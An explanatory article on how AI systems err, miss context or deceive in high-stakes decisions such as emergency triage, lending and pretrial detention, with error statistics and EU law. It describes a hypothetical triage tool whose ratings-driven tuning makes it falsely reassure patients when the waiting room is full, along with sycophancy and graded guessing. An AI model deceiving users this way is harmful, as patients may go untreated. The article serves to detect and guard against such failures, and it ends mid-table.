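# AI mistakes, missing context and deception in high-stakes decisions

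## Mistakes, missing context and deception defined

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who sees a doctor first, who gets a loan and whom a court releases before trial. In Rwanda, a national service handled nearly 3.9 million AI-supported consultations for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, between 2019 and 2023, according to Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses among the documented harms from AI errors. They found no combination of methods that ensures the reliability critical fields require.

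A high-stakes decision is one where a mistake is hard to undo and can take away someone's life, health, liberty, livelihood or a large sum of money. Reliance means acting on a system's output without independently confirming that it is right. For example, a doctor who acts on an AI summary of a scan is relying on the summary unless they have also examined the scan.

A hypothetical hospital has a triage tool on tablets in its emergency waiting room. Patients enter their age and symptoms, and the tool returns either "doctor now" or "can wait".

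### Four kinds of system

That tablet could be running very different kinds of software. The simplest kind checks each patient's entries against fixed rules written by doctors and programmers, such as "if a patient over 40 has chest pain, send them to a doctor now". Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), software that only executes human-written rules falls outside the EU's legal definition of AI, though older expert systems that draw conclusions from encoded medical knowledge are included. The term is used more loosely elsewhere. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for prospective studies of AI triage with real patients in primary care and found four, all of which tested a rule-based or decision-tree tool. A hospital that is told about the safety record of "AI triage" should therefore ask which kind of system the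 record comes from.

Developers derive a statistical predictor's rule from records of past cases with known outcomes. Training adjusts the predictor until its results match those outcomes as closely as possible. The predictor then computes an estimate for a new patient, such as an 8% chance of needing intensive care.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model on vast amounts of writing to predict the next token, then commonly adjust it by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

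An agent is typically a language model with tools attached. Given a goal, it works through a series of steps, and at any step it can take an action, such as ordering a blood test or moving a patient up the queue. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents' failures can do more harm because people have fewer chances to intervene.

It also matters who acts on the output. The European Commission treats a recommendation that takes effect automatically as a decision. The tool's output is a recommendation if a nurse reads it on the tablet and then chooses whom to call, but it is a decision, whatever the vendor calls it, if it sets the order of the queue directly.

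### Three ways to mislead

A 58-year-old woman enters jaw pain, nausea and sweating into a triage tool. Together these symptoms can mean a heart attack, and she has entered enough information to worry a triage nurse. The tool returns "can wait", which is wrong. If the tool runs on a language model, the mistake may also be a hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source, with no pattern of gain from misleading anyone. For example, the tool's summary for the doctor might include "no history of heart disease", although nobody entered that.

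The next patient, a man of 45, bumped his head on a cupboard and enters "mild headache" on the tablet. "Can wait" is a sound answer to that, and most doctors who saw only the screen would give it too. But he takes a blood thinner, which makes bleeding inside the skull more likely and more dangerous. The tablet has no question about medicines, so its answer is wrong for him even though it fits what he entered. Li, Reis and colleagues, in *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*, use the term "contextual errors" for outputs like this, which look plausible but miss critical information about the patient or the situation. A nurse at the desk might have noticed the bruises on his arms and asked about them.

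Many tests cannot detect this kind of failure because their designers put every relevant fact into the question. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), for example, required each test message to contain all the clinical facts needed to assign the right level of urgency. A chatbot could score perfectly on that test and still fail the man with the headache. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes experiments in which models did worse when the facts were incomplete and they had to ask follow-up questions or revise a decision as details emerged.

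A third patient arrives on a crowded Saturday night with pain low on the right side of the abdomen, which could be appendicitis. The vendor has been tuning the tool on queue length and the ratings patients give at the tablet. Over months, patients with the same symptoms have started to get "can wait, this is usually nothing serious" more often when the room is full. Some of them go home, the queue shrinks, the score improves, and the next round of tuning strengthens the pattern.

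That is deception, which *AI Deception* (Park and colleagues, 2023) defines as a regular pattern of producing false beliefs in others that serves some outcome other than truth. The definition does not require conscious intent, so the pattern counts as deception even if nobody at the vendor wanted it and nothing in the software resembles a wish to mislead.

One false reassurance on one Saturday would not prove deception. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, propose three observable signs that separate deception from error. The false output becomes more likely the more it benefits the system that produces it, it recurs in similar situations, and it measurably changes what people believe and do. The hospital could check its own records to see whether reassurance becomes more common as the queue grows, whether this happens every weekend, and whether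 the patients who receive it leave.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination counts as deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a form of deception, at the end of the scale where no goal is involved. Chen and colleagues treat the two as separate, as does the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board in its brief *AI Deception*. The narrower definition of deception is more helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on a system, because the two problems have to be addressed differently.

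### The same harm, different remedies

All three patients read "can wait" and may be harmed as a result. Even an expert may be unable to identify the cause from the output alone. Shi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have lacked accurate information and produced a plausible sentence. Its training may have rewarded sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The sentence is the same in each case, so identifying its cause requires other evidence.

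Comparing results with known right answers reveals ordinary errors. The hospital can run last year's patients through the tool, see which heart attack patients it would have sent to the waiting room, and then improve the training data or add a rule that passes doubtful cases to a nurse.

The headache result may well count as correct in that comparison if the doctors who wrote the answer key saw only what the patient had typed. To find missing context, the hospital has to compare the entries with what staff could learn in a minute at the desk, or add one fact at a time and see whether the result changes. It can then fix the input by adding a question about medicines or a link to the patient's record. Retraining on the same entries cannot help because none of them contains the missing fact.

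A useful test for deception varies the incentive while keeping the symptoms fixed. Staff can submit the same hundred sets of symptoms twice, with the waiting room recorded first as full and then as empty. If the share of "can wait" results changes with the queue, something other than the patients' condition is affecting it, and the vendor has to change what the tuning rewards. Chen and colleagues also recommend adversarial testing and outside governance. They describe hallucination as a lack of capability, whereas deception often emerges as capability increases. Waiting for the next version is therefore a reasonable plan for dealing with hallucination but a poor one for deception.

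Real cases can combine these problems. If the vendor dropped the question about medicines because shorter forms earned better ratings, a badly chosen reward created the gap in the input that harms the man with the headache.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 patients use the tablets in a week, and 50 of them need a doctor immediately. A "doctor now" result counts as a flag.

| | Needed a doctor at once | Could wait | Total |
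|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 5 urgent patients whom the tool failed to flag are misses, and the 95 flagged patients who could have waited are false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Triage researchers usually call misses under-triage and false alarms over-triage. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026) links under-triage to late recognition of life-threatening illness, and over-triage to crowding that worsens outcomes. Trained nurses also misclassify a substantial minority of patients, according to the same paper, so a tool is best compared with the nurse it would assist or replace.

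The base rate is how common the condition is among the cases the system will see, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. It strongly affects how likely a flag is to be right. Of the 140 flagged patients, only 45 are urgent, about one in three. At a walk-in clinic where 10 patients in 1,000 are urgent, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 9 of them along with 99 non-urgent patients, so only one flag in twelve would be right.

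Overall accuracy also depends on the base rate. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026) tested six language models on 50 written cases, 25 of which required immediate emergency care, and the models reached 89.11% accuracy. Software that answered "emergency" every time would have got half of the cases right. In the invented hospital, the same software would score 5%, while software that never flagged anyone would score 95% and miss all 50 urgent patients.

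An error rate also depends on which group it is a percentage of. In one study reviewed by Alamoudi and colleagues, researchers compared the advice of a Dutch app called "Should I see a doctor?" with that of telephone nurses for 126 users. The app under-triaged 14 people, who made up 11% of all users but 16% of those whom the nurses would have told to call, giving it a sensitivity of 84%. The gap is wider for a Finnish symptom checker. Its sensitivity was 62.6%, yet 97.6% of its results counted as "safe" because the definition of safe included many results that were less urgent than the nurse's.

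A test's format can also change how many misses it records. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's consumer health chatbot 60 written cases in 16 variants each and reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that this figure came from four cases, which produced 33 misses in 64 responses. They gave six other models the basic version of those cases. Under the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D, the miss rate was 17%. When the cases were reworded as patients would write them and the models answered in free text, the rate was 50%, but all of those misses were advice to get care the same day, graded one step below "emergency department now". They did not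 test ChatGPT Health, so the 52% remains a result for one product, on four emergencies, in one exam format.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. If a tool labels 100 results "90% sure", about 90 of them should be correct; if only 70 are, the tool is overconfident. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, 95.6% of the 1,665 confidence ratings were "high", including those on all 23 missed emergencies, so a nurse who double-checked only the results with lower confidence would have caught none of them.

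These figures hold only for the cases that produced them. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Suppose the hospital's tool learned from young adults in a city and moves to a town with many older patients, whose heart attacks more often come without chest pain. If sensitivity drops from 90% to 70%, misses rise from 5 to 15 among every 50 urgent patients. Even slight changes can reduce accuracy. Stanford Medicine describes an experiment in which researchers altered medical exam questions so that the correct choice became "none of the other answers". The clinical reasoning stayed the same, but accuracy fell by more than a third in some systems. In *Why zero shot clinical predictions are risky*, Bedi, Fries and Shah recommend exposing this weakness by testing a model, without retraining, on a fundamentally different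 patient population.

Statistics like these can't determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Judging whether to rely on a system therefore starts with the decision itself, how much harm each error would do and what the law allows. The next things to consider are the system's typical mistakes and how well it accounts for the situation, followed by the evidence on deception, how useful the system's statements about its own answers are, the record of past failures and the design of the human check.

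## Setting out what a wrong decision costs and what the law allows

Anyone deciding whether to rely on an AI system should first write down what the decision is, whether anyone can undo it, who bears the consequences of each kind of error, and how well people make the decision now. The description should be specific enough to make clear what happens when the choice is wrong. For example, "choosing which patients in the waiting room see a doctor in the next ten minutes" makes the effect of a mistake on a patient much clearer than "using AI for triage" does.

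The harm an error does also depends on the setting in which the system is used. If a nurse walks round the waiting room every half hour, wrongly judging that a patient can wait does less harm than it would in a room that nobody watches.

| Decision | Who bears a miss | Who bears a false alarm | What anyone can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling urgent patients first | The urgent patient who waits | The patients who wait longer behind someone who could have waited | A nurse can move a patient up the queue, until the damage is permanent |
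| Refusing loans to likely defaulters | The lender | The applicant who would have repaid | The lender can reconsider, but the applicant may have lost the house by then |
| Detaining defendants who are likely to offend before trial | The victim of the new offence | The defendant who would have stayed out of trouble | A court can release the defendant but cannot give back the lost weeks or the lost job |

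Any patient at the hospital could suffer either error, so everyone there has an interest in a sensible balance between the two. In loan and detention decisions, the two errors harm different people, and whoever sets the balance may be harmed by only one of them.

### How well people decide now

An AI system that misses 10% of urgent patients does worse than nurses who miss 5%, but better than nurses who miss 20%. Current practice is often worse than people assume.

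For two centuries, doctors have listened with stethoscopes for valvular heart disease, in which a heart valve leaks or fails to open fully. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease*, a review of the evidence, puts general practitioners' sensitivity for significant disease at 44% and their specificity at 69%. Cardiologists who listened to recordings had slightly higher specificity but missed about as many cases. A UK study, *Development and validation of AI-Enhanced auscultation for valvular heart disease screening*, trained a neural network on stethoscope recordings and compared it with general practitioners. According to EMJ's *AI Stethoscope Detects Valvular Heart Disease*, the doctors' sensitivity was 62% and their specificity 64%, and the network did better on both. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* attributes the stethoscope's limited accuracy partly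 to clinicians disagreeing about what they hear.

Judges disagree too. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Unless those two judges saw very different cases, at least one of them was often wrong.

Some human errors leave no record. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but never whether the people it refused would have. A court cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Records of such decisions therefore show mistaken approvals and releases but not mistaken refusals and detentions, and any comparison of people and software based on those records has the same gap.

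The hospital has an easier task because it can run the tablets for a month without showing anyone the results, while nurses triage as usual. Senior doctors who have seen neither the tablets' results nor the nurses' decisions can then judge who needed urgent care. The hospital can use their judgments to calculate both error rates for the tool and for the nurses on the same patients. It should also ask what else the money could buy, since a second triage nurse might prevent more misses than the software does.

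### The probability at which to act

Suppose a system estimates the probability *p* that a patient needs a doctor at once. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm if an urgent patient is left to wait. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the extra harm if a patient who could have waited goes first. Leaving the patient in the waiting room then has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and calling the doctor has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Calling the doctor is better when

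*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 5) = 1/6, or about 17%. Among six patients who each have a one-in-six chance of being urgent, calling the doctor for all of them produces on average one correct flag and five false alarms. Together, the five false alarms are exactly as bad as the one miss that calling prevents.

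The threshold depends only on how much worse one error is than the other, so the hospital does not have to put a monetary value on either. It can ask its doctors how many unnecessary urgent examinations they would accept to avoid one missed emergency. If they answer "five", the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, and a patient with an 8% risk waits. If they answer "twenty", the threshold falls to 1/21, or just under 5%, and the same patient is examined urgently.

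A tool that returns only "doctor now" or "can wait" also has a threshold, but its developers chose it. A vendor that tuned the tool to avoid false alarms has in effect decided how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and the hospital should ask what ratio the vendor had in mind. The formula also depends on calibration. If patients the tool rates at 10% are actually urgent 30% of the time, a threshold of 1/6 will leave many patients in the waiting room who should have seen a doctor immediately.

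### An AI stethoscope in 357 patients

The same reasoning applies when comparing two ways of making a decision, even if neither produces a probability. *Artificial-intelligence-enabled digital stethoscope improves point-of-care screening* (2026) tested 357 patients aged 50 or over who were at risk of heart disease. A primary care provider examined each patient with an ordinary stethoscope, and software analysed the sounds from a second examination with an electronic stethoscope. The software had higher sensitivity than usual care (92.3% against 46.2%) but lower specificity (86.9% against 95.6%).

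Thirteen of the 357 patients counted as real cases, or about 36 in every 1,000. The table applies the study's rates to 1,000 such patients.

| Per 1,000 people, 36 with the disease | AI stethoscope | Usual care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 33.2 | 16.6 | 16.6 more |
| Misses | 2.8 | 19.4 | 16.6 fewer |
| False alarms | 126.3 | 42.4 | 83.9 more |

The AI stethoscope has about 17 fewer misses and 84 more false alarms. That is about five extra false alarms for each miss avoided, so the device is the better choice if a miss does more harm than about five false alarms. This matches the earlier threshold of 1/6, because switching to the device adds about 101 flags, and 17 of them, or one in six, are right.

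A false alarm here mostly means that a patient waits, worries and has an ultrasound scan of a heart that turns out not to need treatment. A miss can leave a patient untreated until the disease is advanced. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* describes a trial in which treating a narrowed aortic valve early, before any symptoms, reduced a combined count of deaths, strokes and unplanned hospital stays for heart problems. Many doctors would probably accept more than five scans to avoid a miss like that. That could change in a town with a long waiting list for scans, where each of the 84 extra patients delays somebody else.

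The figure of five could easily have been different, because it depends on how many more cases the software found than the doctors did, and there were only 13 cases. The software found 12 (standard 95% confidence interval about 64% to almost 100%) and the doctors found 6 (about 19% to 75%). The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. If the software had missed one more case and the doctors had found one more, a miss would have to be nearly eight times as bad as a false alarm to justify the device.

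In *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, Hinze reports further caveats from Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation. Trained study coordinators used the electronic stethoscope, so the results may not carry over to a busy doctor in a routine appointment. Several of the researchers were current or former employees of the company that developed the device. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) also reports that the patients came from three primary care settings in one area.

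The results also depend on what counts as a case. The researchers counted only disease that showed on an ultrasound scan and produced an audible murmur, so missing a badly leaking but quiet valve did not count against either method. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* lists a much lower sensitivity (39%) and specificity (82%) for valve disease with murmur software from Eko Health. Hardner (2026) names Eko Health as the maker of the device in the 357-patient study. Both figures are below those for usual care in that study, and a method that is worse on both is the worse choice however a clinic weighs missed cases against false alarms. The two results do not contradict each other, because the patients and possibly the software differed, but a clinic would need to know which result is closer to its own situation.

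The base rate can change the answer more than any of this. The study's median age was 70. In a younger group where only 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, the same accuracy would prevent fewer than 5 misses and add 86 false alarms. A miss would then have to be about 19 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the extra false alarms.

Even an accurate device may change little if people stop using it. Hinze also describes a randomised trial of AI stethoscopes in 205 UK primary care practices with about 1.55 million registered patients. After 12 months, the practices that received the devices had not detected significantly more heart failure, valve disease or atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. Use declined over time, and clinicians said the device did not fit their workflow. Detection was higher among patients who had an AI examination than among similar patients who did not.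 Some of that gap may reflect doctors' choices about whom to examine, since matching patients on their records cannot capture everything a doctor notices.

### Where expected cost is a poor guide

Expected cost is an average, so it suits a clinic that examines thousands of hearts and can offset losses in some cases with gains in others. It is much less suitable when one error could be catastrophic. Suppose an AI system controls the pressure in a chemical plant, and an explosion would be a million times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown. Minimizing expected cost then means shutting down whenever the probability of an explosion exceeds about one in a million. No ordinary test can show that a system's estimates are accurate at that level. Even 3,000 trials without a failure would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about one in 1,000. A fixed limit, such as a mechanical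 valve that releases the pressure regardless of the software's output, is safer here.

The formula compares acting now with not acting, but it is often also possible to wait and find out more, which matters when a decision is irreversible. An immigration court that delays a deportation for a week to check a machine translation can still order the deportation afterwards. If it goes ahead without checking and the translation was wrong, it may be unable to repair the harm. When only one option is reversible, it can be worth choosing even if the probability is somewhat past the threshold.

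Adding up costs also treats one person's loss as if another person's gain could cancel it. Suppose a lender loses $10,000 when a borrower defaults and $1,000 in profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid. If it counts only its own costs, it should refuse anyone whose risk of default exceeds 1,000/11,000, or about 9%. But if a wrongly refused applicant also loses $4,000 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, each wrong refusal costs $5,000 in total, and the threshold rises to 5,000/15,000, or about 33%. The lender therefore has a reason to refuse applicants whose risk is between 9% and 33%, although lending to them would cost less overall.

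Even a total that includes everyone's costs can hide an unfair result. A triage tool that prevents ten misses a year among men but adds five among women lowers the total while making women worse off. Counting misses separately for each group would show this, but the cost formula cannot determine whether the trade-off is acceptable. People who bear the risk and gain nothing from the system have the strongest claim to a say in that decision, and the law gives some of them rights that do not depend on the total.

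### The EU's rules for high-risk AI

A system can be unlawful to use even if it does well in every cost comparison. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets rules according to how much harm a use could do. It bans some uses, including social scoring and harmful manipulation or deception by AI. Those bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

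Below the banned uses are those that the Act classes as high-risk. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes systems that:

- triage emergency patients or set priorities for ambulances
- assess creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud
- set prices for life and health insurance
- filter job applications, or influence promotion and dismissal
- decide who is eligible for public benefits
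- estimate the risk that someone will offend or reoffend
- help judges to research facts and law and apply the law to a case.

The hospital's tablet would therefore be high-risk, unless it runs only on fixed rules. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. An AI stethoscope could qualify this way if EU medical device rules require an outside body to assess it.

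The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Whether this oversight catches errors depends on how an organisation designs the human check.

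These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in late 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it law in July 2026. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for helping developers comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has since updated, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

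If a vendor sells the first unit of a triage tool before the new start date, the high-risk rules will apply to that model only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. A private hospital that buys an older model could therefore use it for years without the Act's protections, so it should ask the vendor to include the same controls in the contract.

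### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's examples are automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement.

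An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person gives explicit consent. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use health data also require suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. These limits matter to the hospital if the tablet sets the order of the queue by itself.

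Many organisations assume that Article 22 no longer concerns them if they keep a person at the end of the process. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), addressed that assumption in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked to see the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

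Under that argument, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court rejected the argument and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when making, carrying out or ending a contract, as the National Law Review reports. The court noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

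Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that the judgment was the court's first interpretation of Article 22. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that it also settled that the article is a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it to benefit from it. The court left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception. For buyers and sellers of scores, legal exposure depends on what people do with the output. A lender can estimate its exposure by counting how often its staff depart from the score. If they almost never do, their presence may not be enough to take the decision outside Article 22.

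This rule may change. The Commission has proposed moving away from the general ban and making automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels. The digital rights network EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped that proposal. On 22 October 2026, White wrote in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed their negotiating position the day before but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Until the two sides agree on a new law, the current Article 22 applies.

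US law tends to regulate particular kinds of decision. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, a lender may refuse an application automatically, but the applicant is entitled to a statement of the specific reasons. The lender must provide those reasons whatever software it uses and whoever supplied it. A US lender that bought a score without learning what went into it could therefore be unable to give an applicant in OQ's position the reasons the law requires.

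## Finding out which mistakes the system makes, and why

Hospitals have long experience with human mistakes. Staff mark the limb before an operation so that the surgeon operates on the correct one, and they count the instruments afterwards so that none stays inside the patient. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that people can design such safeguards because they can usually guess where other people will err. A person's mistakes cluster at the edge of what they know, so someone who fails one calculus problem will probably fail the next. Mistakes also become more common when people are tired or distracted. People who make mistakes in a subject also tend to admit that they don't know it, so the same person may well answer "I don't know" to a third calculus problem.

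Language models, in their account, make mistakes at seemingly random points. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to say that cabbages eat goats, and it sounds equally confident in both cases. If that is right, a senior nurse can learn what to trust a new colleague with by asking a few hard questions, but would learn little about how the tablet handles easy cases by asking it the same questions.

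Schneier and Sanders also concede some similarities between AI mistakes and human ones. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, as they alter people's answers in opinion polls. Models lean towards words that were common in their training data, much as people lean towards whatever comes to mind first. Some models, like some readers, lose track of facts in the middle of a long document.

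### How far the contrast holds for current models

The essay dates from January 2025, and newer evidence supports only part of it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and there was no family that they always failed. Yet on average they solved only 85.8% of the families without a single error across repeated attempts and variants. The best result was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates do not apply to everyday questions, because the researchers chose prompts on which a failure would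 be surprising.

Visual perception tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This suggests that current models' errors cluster where a person would not think to look for them, since models of the kind that help prove new theorems can still make mistakes in simple tasks such as counting mugs.

How difficult a task is for people only partly predicts how difficult it is for models. *RIDE* (2025) compared human difficulty ratings for 2,000 competition maths questions with the accuracy of 35 models and found a correlation of about −0.52, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as the human rating rose. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts failed. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI grading of short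 school answers, found no reliable link between the questions on which human graders disagreed and those on which models graded badly. A hospital testing a model therefore needs to include cases that its nurses find easy.

Asking the model which cases are hard is also not enough. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems from 1 to 10. They recognised the very hardest problems, but for the rest, their ratings barely predicted whether they answered correctly.

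The claim that models do not admit ignorance is now the most outdated. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. The models gave that answer 66% of the time. The worst made up an answer for 92% of the species and the best for 0.5%. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often a model answers a factual question wrongly when it could have admitted that it did not know. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* quoted the company's figures as 28% for one leading model and 94% for another. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2% on an updated version of the test. Some products now admit ignorance most of the time and others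 hardly ever do, so a buyer has to test the one on offer.

### Shortcuts learned from data

Training rewards a predictor for matching past outcomes, whichever features it uses. Suppose most heart attack patients in the hospital's records arrived by ambulance. A predictor can then score well by giving a lot of weight to how patients arrived. If it does, a woman whose husband drives her in will get a lower risk estimate than a woman with the same symptoms who comes by ambulance, even though their hearts are in the same state.

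Measuring overall accuracy will not reveal this shortcut if the test cases come from the same records, because the shortcut also gives the right answer in most of those cases. The hospital can find it by entering the same symptoms twice and changing only how the patient arrived.

Language models pick up shortcuts from text. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on everyday questions in which a prominent detail points towards the wrong answer. For example, a short distance to the car wash makes walking seem sensible, but the car has to get there too. How natural a question sounded had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how hard it was for the models, so contrived wording probably doesn't explain the failures.

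### Distribution shift

When a predictor is given a kind of case that was absent from its training data, it applies the same rule and returns a number that looks like any other. Suppose the hospital's predictor was trained on adults, and the hospital then starts using it in the children's ward. A resting heart rate of 140 is alarming in an adult but normal in a young baby, so the tool will raise false alarms about healthy babies. It may also miss a newborn whose heart rate has fallen to 70, because that rate is normal in an adult.

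The shift can be much less obvious. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* gives children's spelling as one reason models grade school answers badly. A teacher easily reads "becos", but a misspelt word can break into tokens that rarely appeared together in a model's training data. Patients who type on a tablet while in pain, or in their second language, also produce text unlike the tidy case descriptions in a medical exam.

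### A proxy target

Developers often cannot record what they want to predict, so they train on something that usually correlates with it. The hospital wants to know who needs intensive care, but its records show only who was admitted to it. On nights when the unit was full, some patients who needed a bed there went to an ordinary ward, and the predictor learns to predict that similar patients do not need one. If doctors gave the last free beds to younger patients, it also learns to rate older patients as less urgent.

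Testing this predictor against the same records makes it look excellent, because the outcomes used as correct answers contain the same flaw. More data of the same kind only helps it match the wrong target more closely. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) worry that if developers specify the training objective badly, the gap between that objective and the intended one will account for most of the remaining error as models become more capable. They did not measure this effect, because they believe the tasks they tested had no meaningful gap of this kind. Their concern is still a good reason to ask a vendor exactly which recorded outcome the system was trained to predict, and to have doctors judge a sample of cases independently of that outcome.

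### Sensitivity to wording

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token from all the text it is given, including the parts that do not matter. When "can wait" and "doctor now" are almost equally probable, an irrelevant phrase can change which one the model outputs.

*Wrong and More Confident* tested this by adding red herrings, details with no bearing on the answer, to the economics problems. They did the most damage on problems the models rated as easy. Hospital staff should therefore check, even for simple cases, that a patient who adds "I got back from holiday yesterday" to a description of a sprained wrist gets the same result as one who does not.

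### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The paper explains such answers in two stages.

The problem starts when a model learns to predict text. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen from other people's. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data helps estimate how many similar facts do not appear at all. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to answer at least 20% of birthday questions falsely right after this stage, even if every statement in the data is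 true.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

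The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. If the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, each error costs 3 points, and the guess with a 20% chance now scores 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. This is the same kind of threshold as the one for calling a doctor.

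Results for two older models on a test of obscure facts show how much the scoring matters. The percentages come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), and the last two rows show the resulting scores under the two scoring rules.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
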